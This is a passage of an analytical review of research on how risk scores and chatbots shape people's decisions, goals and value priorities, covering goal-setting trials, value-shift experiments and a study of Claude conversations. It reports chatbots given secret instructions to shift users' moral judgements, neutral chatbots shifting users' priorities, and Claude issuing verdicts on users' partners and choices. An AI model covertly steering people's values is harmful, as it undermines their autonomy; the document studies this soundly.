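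This is a weak test of whether scores change how much weight judges give to risk, because the Pennsylvania tool didn't show judges a score. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the tool to a box with the words "Additional Information" for people at either low or high risk. The box prompted judges to order a background report, but they already had settled habits about when to order one. The sample was also small. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, though she argues that these judges were probably more interested in the tool than most.

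The studies of officials are a strong reason not to apply Green and Chen's percentages to real courts and agencies. Officials may not notice a score, may distrust it, or may have already reached a decision. But none of these studies measured perceived risk separately from decisions, so they can't show that officials who do use a score still give risk the same weight. Officials elsewhere have responded more strongly. Pruss cites research from Kentucky, where a pretrial tool increased racial disparities because judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. This mechanism differs from the one Green and Chen propose because it depends on which defendants' recommendations judges follow.

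### Who decides how much risk should count

Giving risk more weight can be appropriate when the law requires officials to consider it and they have been neglecting it. Imai and colleagues note that Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime, along with other factors. A judge there who had paid too little attention to the risk of new crime would follow the law more closely if a score led her to give it more weight. The same score would be harder to defend in New York, where, they say, the law focuses only on the risk of missing court.

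Some of Green and Chen's own results support this defence. In their pretrial simulation, the change in weighting reduced detention for both racial groups and raised the share of decisions that matched defendants' later behaviour from 57.7% to 60.4%. Someone who thinks judges should jail fewer low-risk people and more high-risk people could welcome that change, despite the wider racial gap. The loan result is harder to defend, because turning away more of the risky applicants works against the aim of lending to people banks won't serve.

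Green and Chen reply that nobody decided on the change. Legislators who approve a tool to improve predictions have not voted to make risk count for more, and officials who don't notice that they are weighing risk differently can't report the change. A statute that lists the factors a judge must consider usually doesn't set their weights, so it can't show that legislators intended the new balance.

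It can be difficult to tell what the public wants, as it was in Pennsylvania. In 2010, the legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk instrument, which suggests that legislators wanted judges to consider risk. But the more than 100 public testimonies the commission received between 2017 and 2019 were overwhelmingly negative. People who testify are not a representative sample, so we can't infer from the testimonies what most residents thought. Still, the opposition shows that a mandate for a tool is poor evidence that the public agrees on how judges should use it.

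The reply also applies to the weights that officials used before they had scores. No legislature chose how much each judge should care about a missed court date, and judges differ. But a score could move many officials in the same direction at once. Green and Chen therefore want governments to test how people use these tools, and to debate the likely effects, before adopting them.

That debate would be easier if the weights were explicit. Imai and colleagues show how to do this by assigning a cost c₀ to a bad outcome, such as a new crime, and a cost c₁ to an unnecessarily harsh decision. For a simple choice between a signed promise and a cash bond, their rule amounts to requiring the bond when

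p(1 + c₀) > s × c₁

where p is the probability that the bond would prevent the bad outcome and s is the probability that the person would cause no trouble either way. If p is 10%, s is 70% and c₁ is 1, the bond is justified only when c₀ is above 6. In the Dane County data, a signed promise was the better choice for the vast majority of cases unless the cost of a bad outcome was much higher than the cost of unnecessary harshness. A legislature could debate whether it should be, and then check whether judges' decisions reflect the answer.

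## Personal goals written by a language model

A risk score could change only how the judges and caseworkers balanced aims they already had, but a chat assistant can also supply the aims. Someone who doesn't know what she wants from the coming year can describe the past year to a chatbot and get back a finished list of goals. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people care about goals they get this way and act on them.

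In early 2026, the researchers recruited 470 US adults who had not yet made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups. One group read a short definition of SMART goals, a popular checklist for making goals specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other group received three goals of the same length that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drawn from their reflections and phrased in the first person. They had to retype these goals word for word so that both groups typed a similar amount.

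A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every goal against the SMART checklist on a five-point scale. GPT-5.2's goals averaged 4.69 and the participants' own goals averaged 3.70. Human raters who judged 90 of the goals found a similar gap. But the researchers had told GPT-5.2 to satisfy this checklist, so its high score mostly shows that it followed instructions well. The score also doesn't show whether a person wants the goal.

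Participants' own ratings mostly favoured the goals they had written themselves.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Own goals | Model's goals | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | 0.15 (not significant) |

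The researchers had predicted that better-structured goals would leave people at least as confident of achieving them, but people given the model's goals were less confident. Their ratings of importance and ownership also varied more than twice as much as the other group's, so some of them must have liked their goals while others rejected them.

To measure importance, the researchers asked how far people agreed that a goal "reflects what I truly want". This is close to valuation, but it measures how well the goal fits the person. Unlike a priority ranking, it doesn't compare the goal's importance with that of the person's other goals.

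### Two weeks later

After two weeks, 332 of the 470 participants (70.6%) returned, in similar proportions from both groups. They first wrote down their goals from memory. People who had written their own goals remembered them more accurately, although the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. Everyone then saw their goals again and said whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% reported acting on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those with the model's goals.

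Nobody checked these reports, and a single small step counted as progress. People who felt strongly about a goal may also have been more willing to count something they did as progress towards it. Dropout is a smaller worry because the people who returned resembled those who didn't in their initial ownership, commitment and general confidence, though the researchers can't know what the missing 138 did about their goals.

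Among people who returned after two weeks, the gap in commitment had narrowed from about 1.7 points to 1.3. Commitment fell by 0.41 points in the group with their own goals and by 0.05 in the group with the model's goals. Chi and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, meaning that commitment to the model's goals was already too low to fall much. But it was about 4.4 on a scale that goes down to 1, so it could have fallen much further. Some of the early enthusiasm for self-written goals may have worn off instead.

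The researchers had planned to measure importance again but dropped the question because they considered importance stable. That assumption is questionable, because in Simon and colleagues' job-offer study, most of the change in students' ratings had disappeared within a week. Without a second measurement, nobody can tell whether the 1.38-point gap in importance was temporary or lasting.

### Someone else's goals or the wrong goals

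People may have cared less about the model's goals because they hadn't written them, or because the model chose goals that would have mattered less to them even if they had written them.

Someone writing her own goals can use everything she knows about herself, such as her debts, a sick parent or a half-finished novel. The model was given only her reflection, which answered questions about the past and could be as short as 100 words. The researchers also instructed it to give the three goals clearly different themes. If a person's one real ambition was to change jobs, she could write three goals about that, but the model had to write two about something else.

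Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to authorship because both groups wrote the same kind of reflection, but that didn't make the goals themselves comparable. A better test of authorship would let everyone choose their goals and then have the model write the final wording for half the participants. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the goals suited people, and suggest that a model with more personal information might narrow the gap.

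The study also did not measure how much people cared about these goals beforehand. Chi and colleagues mention the IKEA effect, the finding that people value a product more after assembling it themselves. Writing a goal could likewise make it more important to the writer, so part of the gap may be a gain from writing rather than a loss caused by the model.

### Ownership as an explanation

Chi and colleagues think the main cause is a loss of psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. They use an account by Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks, in which this feeling comes from controlling a thing, knowing it closely and putting something of oneself into it. Retyping a goal involves very little of the control, close knowledge or personal investment that writing one does.

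They also draw on Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, according to which people are better motivated when they experience an action as their own choice than when they feel pushed into it. The goal can come from someone else. A patient may start walking every day because her doctor told her to and later do it because she wants to, a process called internalization. A related idea, self-concordance, is how well a goal expresses someone's lasting interests and values. A goal can express these and still feel imposed. For example, a father who values his family may resent software that tells him to spend more time with his children.

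To test the role of ownership, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits the difference between two groups into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't:

total difference = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is the difference in ownership between the groups, and b is the difference in commitment associated with one extra point of ownership within a group. People with the model's goals scored 2.03 points lower on ownership. The published results imply that each point of ownership was associated with about 0.64 points of commitment. Multiplying the two gives 1.29 points, or about 85% of the total 1.52-point difference in commitment. For importance and for confidence in achieving the goal, ownership accounted for enough of the difference that the direct effect was no longer significant.

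In an analysis using the same method, SMART scores explained none of the gap in commitment, importance or confidence. But nearly all the model's goals had the same high score, so the analysis could do little to separate the effect of quality from the effect of authorship.

More seriously, the researchers randomly assigned authorship but not ownership, so within each group the link between ownership and the other ratings is only a correlation. The questions also overlap. Someone who receives a goal she doesn't want will probably disagree that it is "my" goal and that it reflects what she truly wants. In the analysis, her low importance rating would then appear to result from lost ownership, even if the real cause was a badly chosen goal.

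The result for action avoids some of this overlap because the researchers measured ownership two weeks before they asked what people had done. Ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect on action, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. The timing rules out the possibility that acting on a goal made people feel they owned it, and Chi and colleagues say it makes the direction of causation unambiguous. But an unwanted goal could still cause both low ownership on the first day and inaction afterwards.

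Before the experiment, participants answered eight questions about their general self-efficacy, or belief in their ability to do what they set out to do. The losses of ownership and commitment were greater among people who scored low. The published coefficients imply a loss of ownership of about 2.5 points for people one standard deviation below the average and 1.6 points for people one standard deviation above it. Chi and colleagues find this troubling because earlier research suggests that people with low self-efficacy are the most likely to ask AI for help with goals. Their experiment assigned people to the model, so it can't show who would have sought it out.

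The scale itself could produce some of this pattern. Ownership averaged 6.22 out of 7 among people who wrote their own goals, so confident people in that group had little room to score higher than the rest. If confident people tend to rate themselves and their plans more favourably, their scores would stand out mainly among people with the model's goals, where there was plenty of room, even if authorship affected everyone equally.

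### From writing goals to ordering them

This experiment did not involve ranking. Participants who received the model's goals had delegated the writing of them entirely, and they couldn't edit a goal, reject it or ask for another. Someone who asks a chat assistant to rank her to-do list has already chosen the items, such as a tax form and a book chapter, and knows why each is there, so she delegates only their order.

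If the ownership account is right, that should affect her less, because she may feel that doing the tax form first was the assistant's idea while still regarding both tasks as hers. The effect on importance could be much smaller than 1.38 points, or absent, and we can't tell which from the experiment. The experiment is still a reason to be wary of judging a ranking by how sensible it looks, since the model's goals scored better but people acted on them less.

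In a direct test, everyone would write their own goals and rate how much each one matters. Researchers would then randomly assign people to rank their goals themselves, receive an AI ranking or receive no ranking. Two weeks later, people would rate the goals again and report what they had done about each one. If the goals the AI ranked last had lost importance compared with similar goals in the other groups, the ranking would have changed what people valued. Asking people separately how much the goals and their order felt like their own would show which sense of ownership had weakened.

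### Chatbots that question the user

An AI system can also help with goals without writing them. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) asked 543 people in the UK to choose their own goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and work on it with one of five chatbots.

The simplest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, and accepted whatever the person typed. A second led people through scripted steps without a language model. The other three added a language model to those steps. One offered examples tailored to the person's goal, one gave feedback by asking about anything missing, such as a deadline, and one did both. The plans were "implementation intentions", which tie an action to a cue, as in "when I get home on Tuesday, I will go for a run".

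| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Scripted steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Steps and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Steps and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| Steps, suggestions and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Scripted steps improved goals and plans, and adding feedback improved them further, but adding suggestions without feedback did not. Yet people who used the most elaborate chatbot had a significantly weaker intention to act than those who used the simplest one, by about half a standard deviation.

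The evidence on commitment is less clear. Schimpf and colleagues report a non-significant difference of 0.10 points between the simplest and most elaborate chatbots, but their published averages differ by 0.26 points, which would be significant with groups of this size. Even the larger difference is only about 0.4 standard deviations, around a third of the gap Chi and colleagues found when the model wrote the goals.

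Nearly half of the drop in intention had already appeared with the scripted chatbot. The difference between any two rows could be partly chance, but this suggests that planning itself put people off, whether or not AI was involved. Working out when and where to train for a marathon makes it obvious how much time and effort it will take. People were also rating their intention to do the specific thing they had written down, and it is easier to intend to "exercise more" than to run at seven every Tuesday. Schimpf and colleagues consider this possibility, and add that lower commitment may sometimes be a more accurate judgement of what a goal requires. They also suggest that the elaborate chatbots may have made people feel less in control. Since the study ended with the session, it can't show whether the better plans made up for the weaker intentions.

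A later trial followed people for two weeks. In the preprint *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to three ways of setting career goals for the coming month. The first group only typed in three goals. Before settling on their goals, the second group answered written questions about their background, priorities and the work that energised them, and checked whether each draft goal was something they wanted or only felt they should do. The third group discussed similar topics with "Leon", a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and worked out their goals in the conversation.

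Progress after two weeks averaged 3.45 out of 7 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. Only the difference between the coach and no support was significant. The coach's users also had much more specific goals. The three groups did not differ significantly in self-concordance, or in commitment at the start or two weeks later. Unlike in the other two trials, people got better-formed goals from an AI system without a detectable loss of commitment.

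The researchers think the coach's main advantage over the questionnaire was that its users felt more accountable for their progress. In their mediation analysis, accountability added 0.15 points of progress. But the total difference between the coach and the questionnaire was only 0.11 points and could easily be due to chance, so the coach may have had no advantage. If accountability does matter, people can do more about a goal because they expect someone to ask about it, without valuing the goal more.

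The trial relied on people's own reports of their progress, and the analysis included only 323 of the 517 who started. The group without support also spent no time reflecting, and further analysis suggested that structured reflection explained part of the advantage that both the coach and the questionnaire had over this group.

### Which division of labour preserves commitment

Across the three experiments, the loss of commitment was largest when the model both chose and wrote the goals. There was less loss, if any, when people chose their own goal and a chatbot pressed them for details, and no detectable loss when the coach asked about their priorities before any goal was proposed. These results favour letting people choose their own goals and using the AI system to ask questions, first about what they want and then about deadlines and plans. Tailored examples seem the easiest part to leave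 out, because they did little to improve the quality of people's goals.

The comparison is rough because the career coach's users set goals for a month at work, while the chatbot users could choose any goals, and each trial had a different comparison group. Chi and colleagues sensibly recommend that people write a first draft and let the model suggest revisions, but none of the three experiments compared a model that revises a person's goals with one that writes them from scratch.

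### What models decide in ordinary conversations

Outside experiments, people seldom hand over their goals completely. In *I didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 real conversations in which people worked with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing or planning. Their method, CoTrace, uses a language model to break each conversation into a hierarchy. A parent goal, such as an itinerary for a day in Manhattan, contains child goals, such as a plan for the afternoon. These contain requirements that the result either meets or doesn't, such as a rest stop after lunch. CoTrace then estimates how much the person and the chatbot each contributed to shaping the goals and requirements.

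Overall, the chatbots accounted for 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task. They rarely shaped parent goals, contributed more to child goals, and contributed most to requirements. They created 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

These percentages depend on how a model labelled the requirements. One of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with more than 90% of the labels. But a much smaller model traced 77% of requirements to the chatbot, compared with 37% for the model the researchers used. Larger models' labels matched those of the chosen model more closely. The ordering is more reliable than the exact percentages, since the chatbots' share still rose with the level of detail in every simulation in which the researchers corrupted up to 30% of the labels.

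GPT-5.2 decided what Chi and colleagues' participants would aim for, but the people in these conversations mostly decided that for themselves. They left the chatbot choices closer to those inside a priority ranking, such as which criteria to use and how much weight to give each one. Someone who asks "what should I do first?" has set the parent goal and left those details open. Leaving details open may give the chatbot a much larger role. In simulations where another model played the user, the assistant's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user was vague. Real people may react differently, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt less attached to a plan because a chatbot had filled in the details.

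Kim and colleagues tested whether people notice how much a chatbot contributes. Ten participants planned a trip with a chatbot, rated how much each side had contributed, and rated it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. Their ratings of their own part in carrying out the work fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One said, "although I agree with the final outputs, I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On average, though, they gave themselves slightly more credit for shaping the goals, and the chatbot slightly less. With ten people the results are tentative, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seeing CoTrace's scores may have anchored the second ratings.

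## Value priorities after a conversation with a neutral chatbot

Even an assistant that mostly asks questions, as the career coach did, has to choose which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether these choices alone can change people's value priorities, the relative importance they give to broad values such as achievement, security or care for others. In the stock experiment, which Rahman and Desai also worked on, a chatbot argued for a ranking. For this study, the researchers told the chatbots to recommend nothing.

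The researchers randomly divided 200 US adults into four groups of 50. Everyone wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit and filled in a values questionnaire after each one. Each dilemma involved a conflict between someone's own interests and their ties to other people. In one, a person had been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner liked the city they already lived in. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away from a younger sibling who depended on him for care.

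People responded to the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, three groups talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The prompt described the chatbot as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend", and did not name any values. Every conversation opened with the same prewritten message asking for the main things to weigh. People then typed what they liked until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The control group read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma and could not reply.

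### Schwartz's four groups of values

The questionnaire is based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. *A value-based model of job performance* describes the two main oppositions. Openness to change, which includes independence and new experiences, is opposite conservation, which includes security, tradition and conformity. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of achievement and power, is opposite self-transcendence, or concern for the wellbeing of others. Openness and self-enhancement make up what Rahman and colleagues call personal focus, and conservation and self-transcendence make up social focus.

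In the full questionnaire, people read 57 short descriptions of a person and rate how much each one resembles them, from 1 to 6. The researchers split these into three sets of 19 so that nobody rated the same description twice. In a trial with 100 other people, average scores for openness and for self-enhancement differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect the researchers later found. To account for this, they rotated the sets across the three dilemmas and adjusted for any remaining differences.

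Someone who rates every description 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every description 3, because neither puts one value above another. To remove such differences in how people use the scale, the researchers centred the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from their score for each group. A centred score of 0.4 means that the original score was 0.4 points above that person's average. The disadvantage is that centred scores are only relative, so when one goes up, others have to go down.

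The researchers then calculated personal focus as

personal focus = (4 OC + 3 SE) / 7 − (5 CO + 5 ST) / 10

where the letters stand for the four groups. The multipliers are the number of descriptions that measure each group, so the formula is the average of seven personal items minus the average of ten social ones. The two remaining items fall between groups and count only towards the person's average. Zero means that she gives both sides equal weight. Consider an invented person who fills in the questionnaire before and after a conversation.

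| Group | Items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change (OC) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Self-enhancement (SE) | 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Conservation (CO) | 5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Self-transcendence (ST) | 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Before the conversation, her personal side averages (0.8 − 1.8) / 7, or −0.14, and her social side averages (−1.0 + 2.0) / 10, or 0.10, so her personal focus is −0.24. Afterwards, her personal side averages 0.07 and her social side −0.05, so her personal focus is 0.12. Her score has risen by 0.36 points and now favours the personal side instead of the social one. The rise in self-enhancement accounts for 0.21 points of that change, and the falls in conservation and self-transcendence account for the rest.

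Her lower score for self-transcendence doesn't show that she cares less about other people. She might have given those items the same ratings as before and rated other items higher, which would raise her average and lower the centred score. Personal focus avoids this problem because centring takes the same amount off both sides of the formula, so the result is the same as with the original ratings.

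### A shift that faded by the next task

All four groups began on the social side, with average personal focus between −0.47 and −0.29. After the conversations, personal focus had risen more with each chatbot than in the control group, by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) for ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) for Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) for Gemini. All three differences were significant after correction. The differences between the chatbots were small enough to be due to chance.

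Self-enhancement accounted for most of the change, rising by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but people's uncentred ratings of those items changed little. Mainly, people described themselves as more like someone who cares about success and status.

In the questionnaire after the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was significant. Most of the shift therefore disappeared during the third round, which took about six minutes.

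All four groups still finished the session somewhat more personally focused than they started. Giving advice on several such dilemmas may have this effect by itself. Between the second and third questionnaires, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups and rose by 0.11 in the control group, so roughly a third of the convergence came from the control group. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points on each comparison, so the study can't exclude a smaller effect that outlasted the conversation.

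The third dilemma was also new, so someone who had discussed the job offer with Claude might have been thinking about a sick or dependent relative when she answered again. The shift may have faded because time passed, or because a different problem brought different values to mind. If the different problem was the reason, the shift could return when she went back to the job offer, as a person weighing her own offer would do many times.

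After the third dilemma, but not earlier, people in the chatbot groups differed less from one another than people in the control group did in how strongly they favoured some values over others. They had not become more alike in which values they favoured. This difference between the groups held up under several checks, but the researchers have no clear explanation for it, and it depends partly on an increase in variation among the controls.

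### How a list of considerations could change priorities

A chatbot can influence someone's priorities without ranking anything, because a list of considerations divides up her attention. Suppose she asks what to weigh in the job dilemma, and the reply lists salary, seniority, future prospects and the relationship. If she gives each item equal attention, three quarters of her attention goes to the career. If the reply had combined the first three items into "career", that share would have been half. Jacobi and Hobbs found this splitting bias in formal decision analysis, and it can occur without a false statement or a recommendation.

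Emphasis can add to this as the conversation goes on. She asks a follow-up question about salary, the first item, and the chatbot answers at length and ends with another question about salary. After five messages she may have thought of six reasons for taking the job and two for staying, even though the first list looked balanced. She has chosen most of the topics herself, so she would have little reason to suspect the list.

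Some of the results fit this account. The opening message left the choice of considerations to the chatbot, and each chatbot gave different participants very similar replies about the same dilemma. People also carried material from the conversation into their advice, which shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with the same chatbot's messages to someone else about the same dilemma.

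How much material people took from their conversations did not predict how far their priorities moved. A more direct test would be to count how much of each conversation dealt with personal interests and how much with obligations to others, then check whether people's scores moved accordingly. An experimenter could also keep the list the same except for the number of career items. Rahman and colleagues think it plausible that the chatbots passed on a leaning towards personal focus that audits have found in models' output, but their experiment can't confirm this because all three chatbots moved people the same way.

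### What the control group rules out

The control group is more informative than one without AI would have been. Its members worked through the same dilemmas and questionnaires, saw the same label identifying the writer as an AI assistant, and read about 350 words that the researchers had combined from the three models' output. The shift therefore can't be due only to thinking about a dilemma, answering the questions repeatedly or reading AI-written text of that kind.

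However, the text kept to considerations already in the dilemma, while the live chatbots could introduce new ones. People who chatted also spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second round and had to put their thoughts into words. Spending longer on a stranger's problem might make anyone more sympathetic to what that person wants, and in these dilemmas the writer was the one who stood to gain or lose. Typing answers to a fixed set of questions or talking with a friend might have had the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time and reflection.

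It would help to add a group that wrote about the dilemma without AI for as long as the others chatted. If personal focus rose just as much in that group, the cause would be reflection, but if it rose only in the chatbot groups, the content of the replies would be a much more likely cause.

### Whether a questionnaire answer is a value

Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, and the order in which a person ranks them usually changes only over years. By that definition, an effect that fades in minutes can't be a change in a person's values. Rahman and colleagues accept this and claim only that the conversation changed which values were active while people made a judgement. They cite earlier research in which the active values best predicted what people chose.

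The answers could also have changed without any change in values. Self-enhancement scores came from only three descriptions each time, and the average rise equalled moving up one step on about half of them. Someone who has just discussed salaries and promotions may more easily remember times when she was ambitious, and so describe herself as ambitious without wanting success any more than before. She may also read the descriptions differently. Politeness towards the researchers is a less likely explanation, because they didn't reveal their interest in values until the end.

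Behaviour would help to settle this. All 200 people wrote advice in the second round, 150 of them straight after a conversation, but the researchers didn't score whether the advice favoured the writer's own interests or those of the family. If people who had chatted were more likely to say "take the job", the shift would have affected a judgement that someone might act on. Without that evidence, the experiment shows only a temporary shift in what people reported about themselves.

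Even a temporary shift in priorities could matter, because people usually consult an assistant while they are deciding, and a choice made during the shift can last much longer than the shift itself. Someone who consults an assistant before every large decision could make each one with slightly altered priorities, although questionnaires she answered between decisions would show no change in her priorities. The researchers did not test repeated use or decisions in which participants had a personal stake.

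People also couldn't have been expected to notice the shift in their priorities. They rated all three chatbots favourably, and seven ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness and intelligence together explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far their priorities shifted, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also warn that a system that asks people about their values straight after a conversation may record priorities that the conversation itself made more prominent.

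### Shifts that lasted longer

Some conversations have had more lasting effects, although the best-known result is weaker than it first appears. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to change the rating. For the other four, it discussed neutral subjects, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

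The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating of an act was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, average ratings of the acts it had defended fell from 7.48 before the chat to 6.98 just after it, and were 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 people it had also urged to be stricter about other acts, average ratings of those other acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Average ratings of the control acts did not change significantly.

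The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues checked for this by dividing the control acts into those rated above and below 5. Right after the chats, ratings had moved significantly only for the acts people had discussed, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks, ratings of the high control acts also fell significantly, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had defended stayed about the same.

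The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. It also means the control ratings were catching up, so the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. The paper reports the change from before the chat to just after it, and from then to the follow-up, but for these matched acts it reports no test of the change over the whole two weeks. Some of the persuasion may well have lasted, but probably less than the averages suggest.

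*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) provides further evidence of lasting effects. One chatbot favoured deontological reasoning, which judges acts by duties and rules, and another favoured utilitarian reasoning, which judges them by their consequences. Two weeks later, the deontological chatbot's influence had weakened, but people were still more deontological than at the start. The utilitarian chatbot's influence had not weakened significantly.

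These chatbots argued for a conclusion, which may be why their effects lasted longer than a thinking partner's. But the experiments also measured those effects differently. Teng and colleagues asked people about the same acts they had discussed, so people could repeat an argument they remembered or their own last answer. Rahman and colleagues used new descriptions after a new dilemma, which is a stricter test of whether people's values had shifted. Neither experiment included both kinds of chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of asking the same question twice.

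Psychologists were changing people's reported values long before chatbots. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed experiments designed to do this. Rahman and colleagues summarise the 25 experiments it covered as showing small to medium effects. The methods included asking people to give reasons for a named value, exposing them to cues related to it, making them dissatisfied with their own priorities and reminding them of death. The thinking-partner chatbots had an effect of about the same size without naming any value.

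A few of these exercises have had effects that outlasted the session. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv designed a 30-minute exercise that encourages people to convince themselves to care about others, and its effects were still detectable four weeks later. People may hold on to reasons they came up with themselves. If so, an assistant that gets users to argue for a priority could influence them for longer than one that lists considerations, even though it seems to leave more of the thinking to them.

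### Value judgements in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often people let an AI system decide what matters to them, which laboratory chats can't show. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A language model rated each conversation for several kinds of "disempowerment potential". One of these, value judgement distortion potential, is the risk that a person who hands over a moral or personal judgement to the AI will end up with one that doesn't reflect their own values.

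In an example from Anthropic, someone deciding whether to quit a job starts to put titles and pay above the creative fulfilment she really cares about. This resembles the shift towards self-enhancement in the thinking-partner experiment.

| Level | What it looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to say what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
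| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Together, these made up about 2% of conversations, and three quarters of those were mild. In the moderate and severe cases, Claude most often judged someone's character, such as by calling a partner "toxic", or told the user what to do. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely objected to them. Every kind of disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which reached at least a moderate level of one kind.

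The exact rates are uncertain. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between 1 in 210 and 1 in 2,100. The figures are also per conversation rather than per user, so they can't show whether a few users account for most of the serious cases.

The rates measure the risk that users' value judgements will be distorted. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in the main sample where this had demonstrably happened. They rightly treat this as weak evidence of safety, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Some conversations in a separate set, which users had chosen to rate, did show signs of distortion. These got fewer thumbs-up than average, while conversations with only the potential for distortion got more.

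The method would also have missed the kind of influence Rahman and colleagues found. It classifies a conversation as having no potential for value distortion if the AI offers several perspectives, helps the user clarify her own values and doesn't impose a judgement. The thinking partners had instructions to do much the same, but people's reported priorities still changed.

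## Systems that show people an estimate of their own priorities

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can tell a person what her priorities are, for example that she tends to put urgent work ahead of important work. She may accept this more readily than advice, because it sounds like a fact about her. But people often form preferences while answering questions, so a description of someone's priorities could help create those priorities, even if the description is wrong at first. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, using descriptions they had made up.

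### False feedback about kidney decisions

The researchers ran three studies with US residents from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants decided which of two 40-year-old patients should receive a donor kidney. In each pair, one patient would live longer after the transplant and the other had more children to support. The researchers measured how often each participant chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

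In the first study, 91 people made ten decisions, each between two patients, and then read a message that was supposedly from an AI model. The message, assigned at random, said they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. They then made the same ten decisions in a new order, and their choices hardly changed. The researchers suspected that people had settled on a rule during the first ten decisions, which would have been easy because one patient in every pair had 20 years to live and no dependents.

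In the second study, with 322 people, the researchers gave the feedback before the decisions. Participants first rated how much features such as race should matter in allocating kidneys, and believed that an AI system would use their answers to assess them. The features did not include life expectancy or dependents. Four groups then read that they cared more about one of these two than the other, and two of those groups also had to say immediately whether they agreed. A fifth group got no feedback. Everyone then made 20 decisions. In the third study, with 369 people, the researchers attributed some of the feedback to "expert psychologists" instead of AI.

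| Feedback before the decisions | Chose longer life expectancy, second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you favour life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| The same, then "do you agree?" | 56% | not tested |
| AI: you favour dependents | 40% | 42% |
| The same, then "do you agree?" | 49% | not tested |
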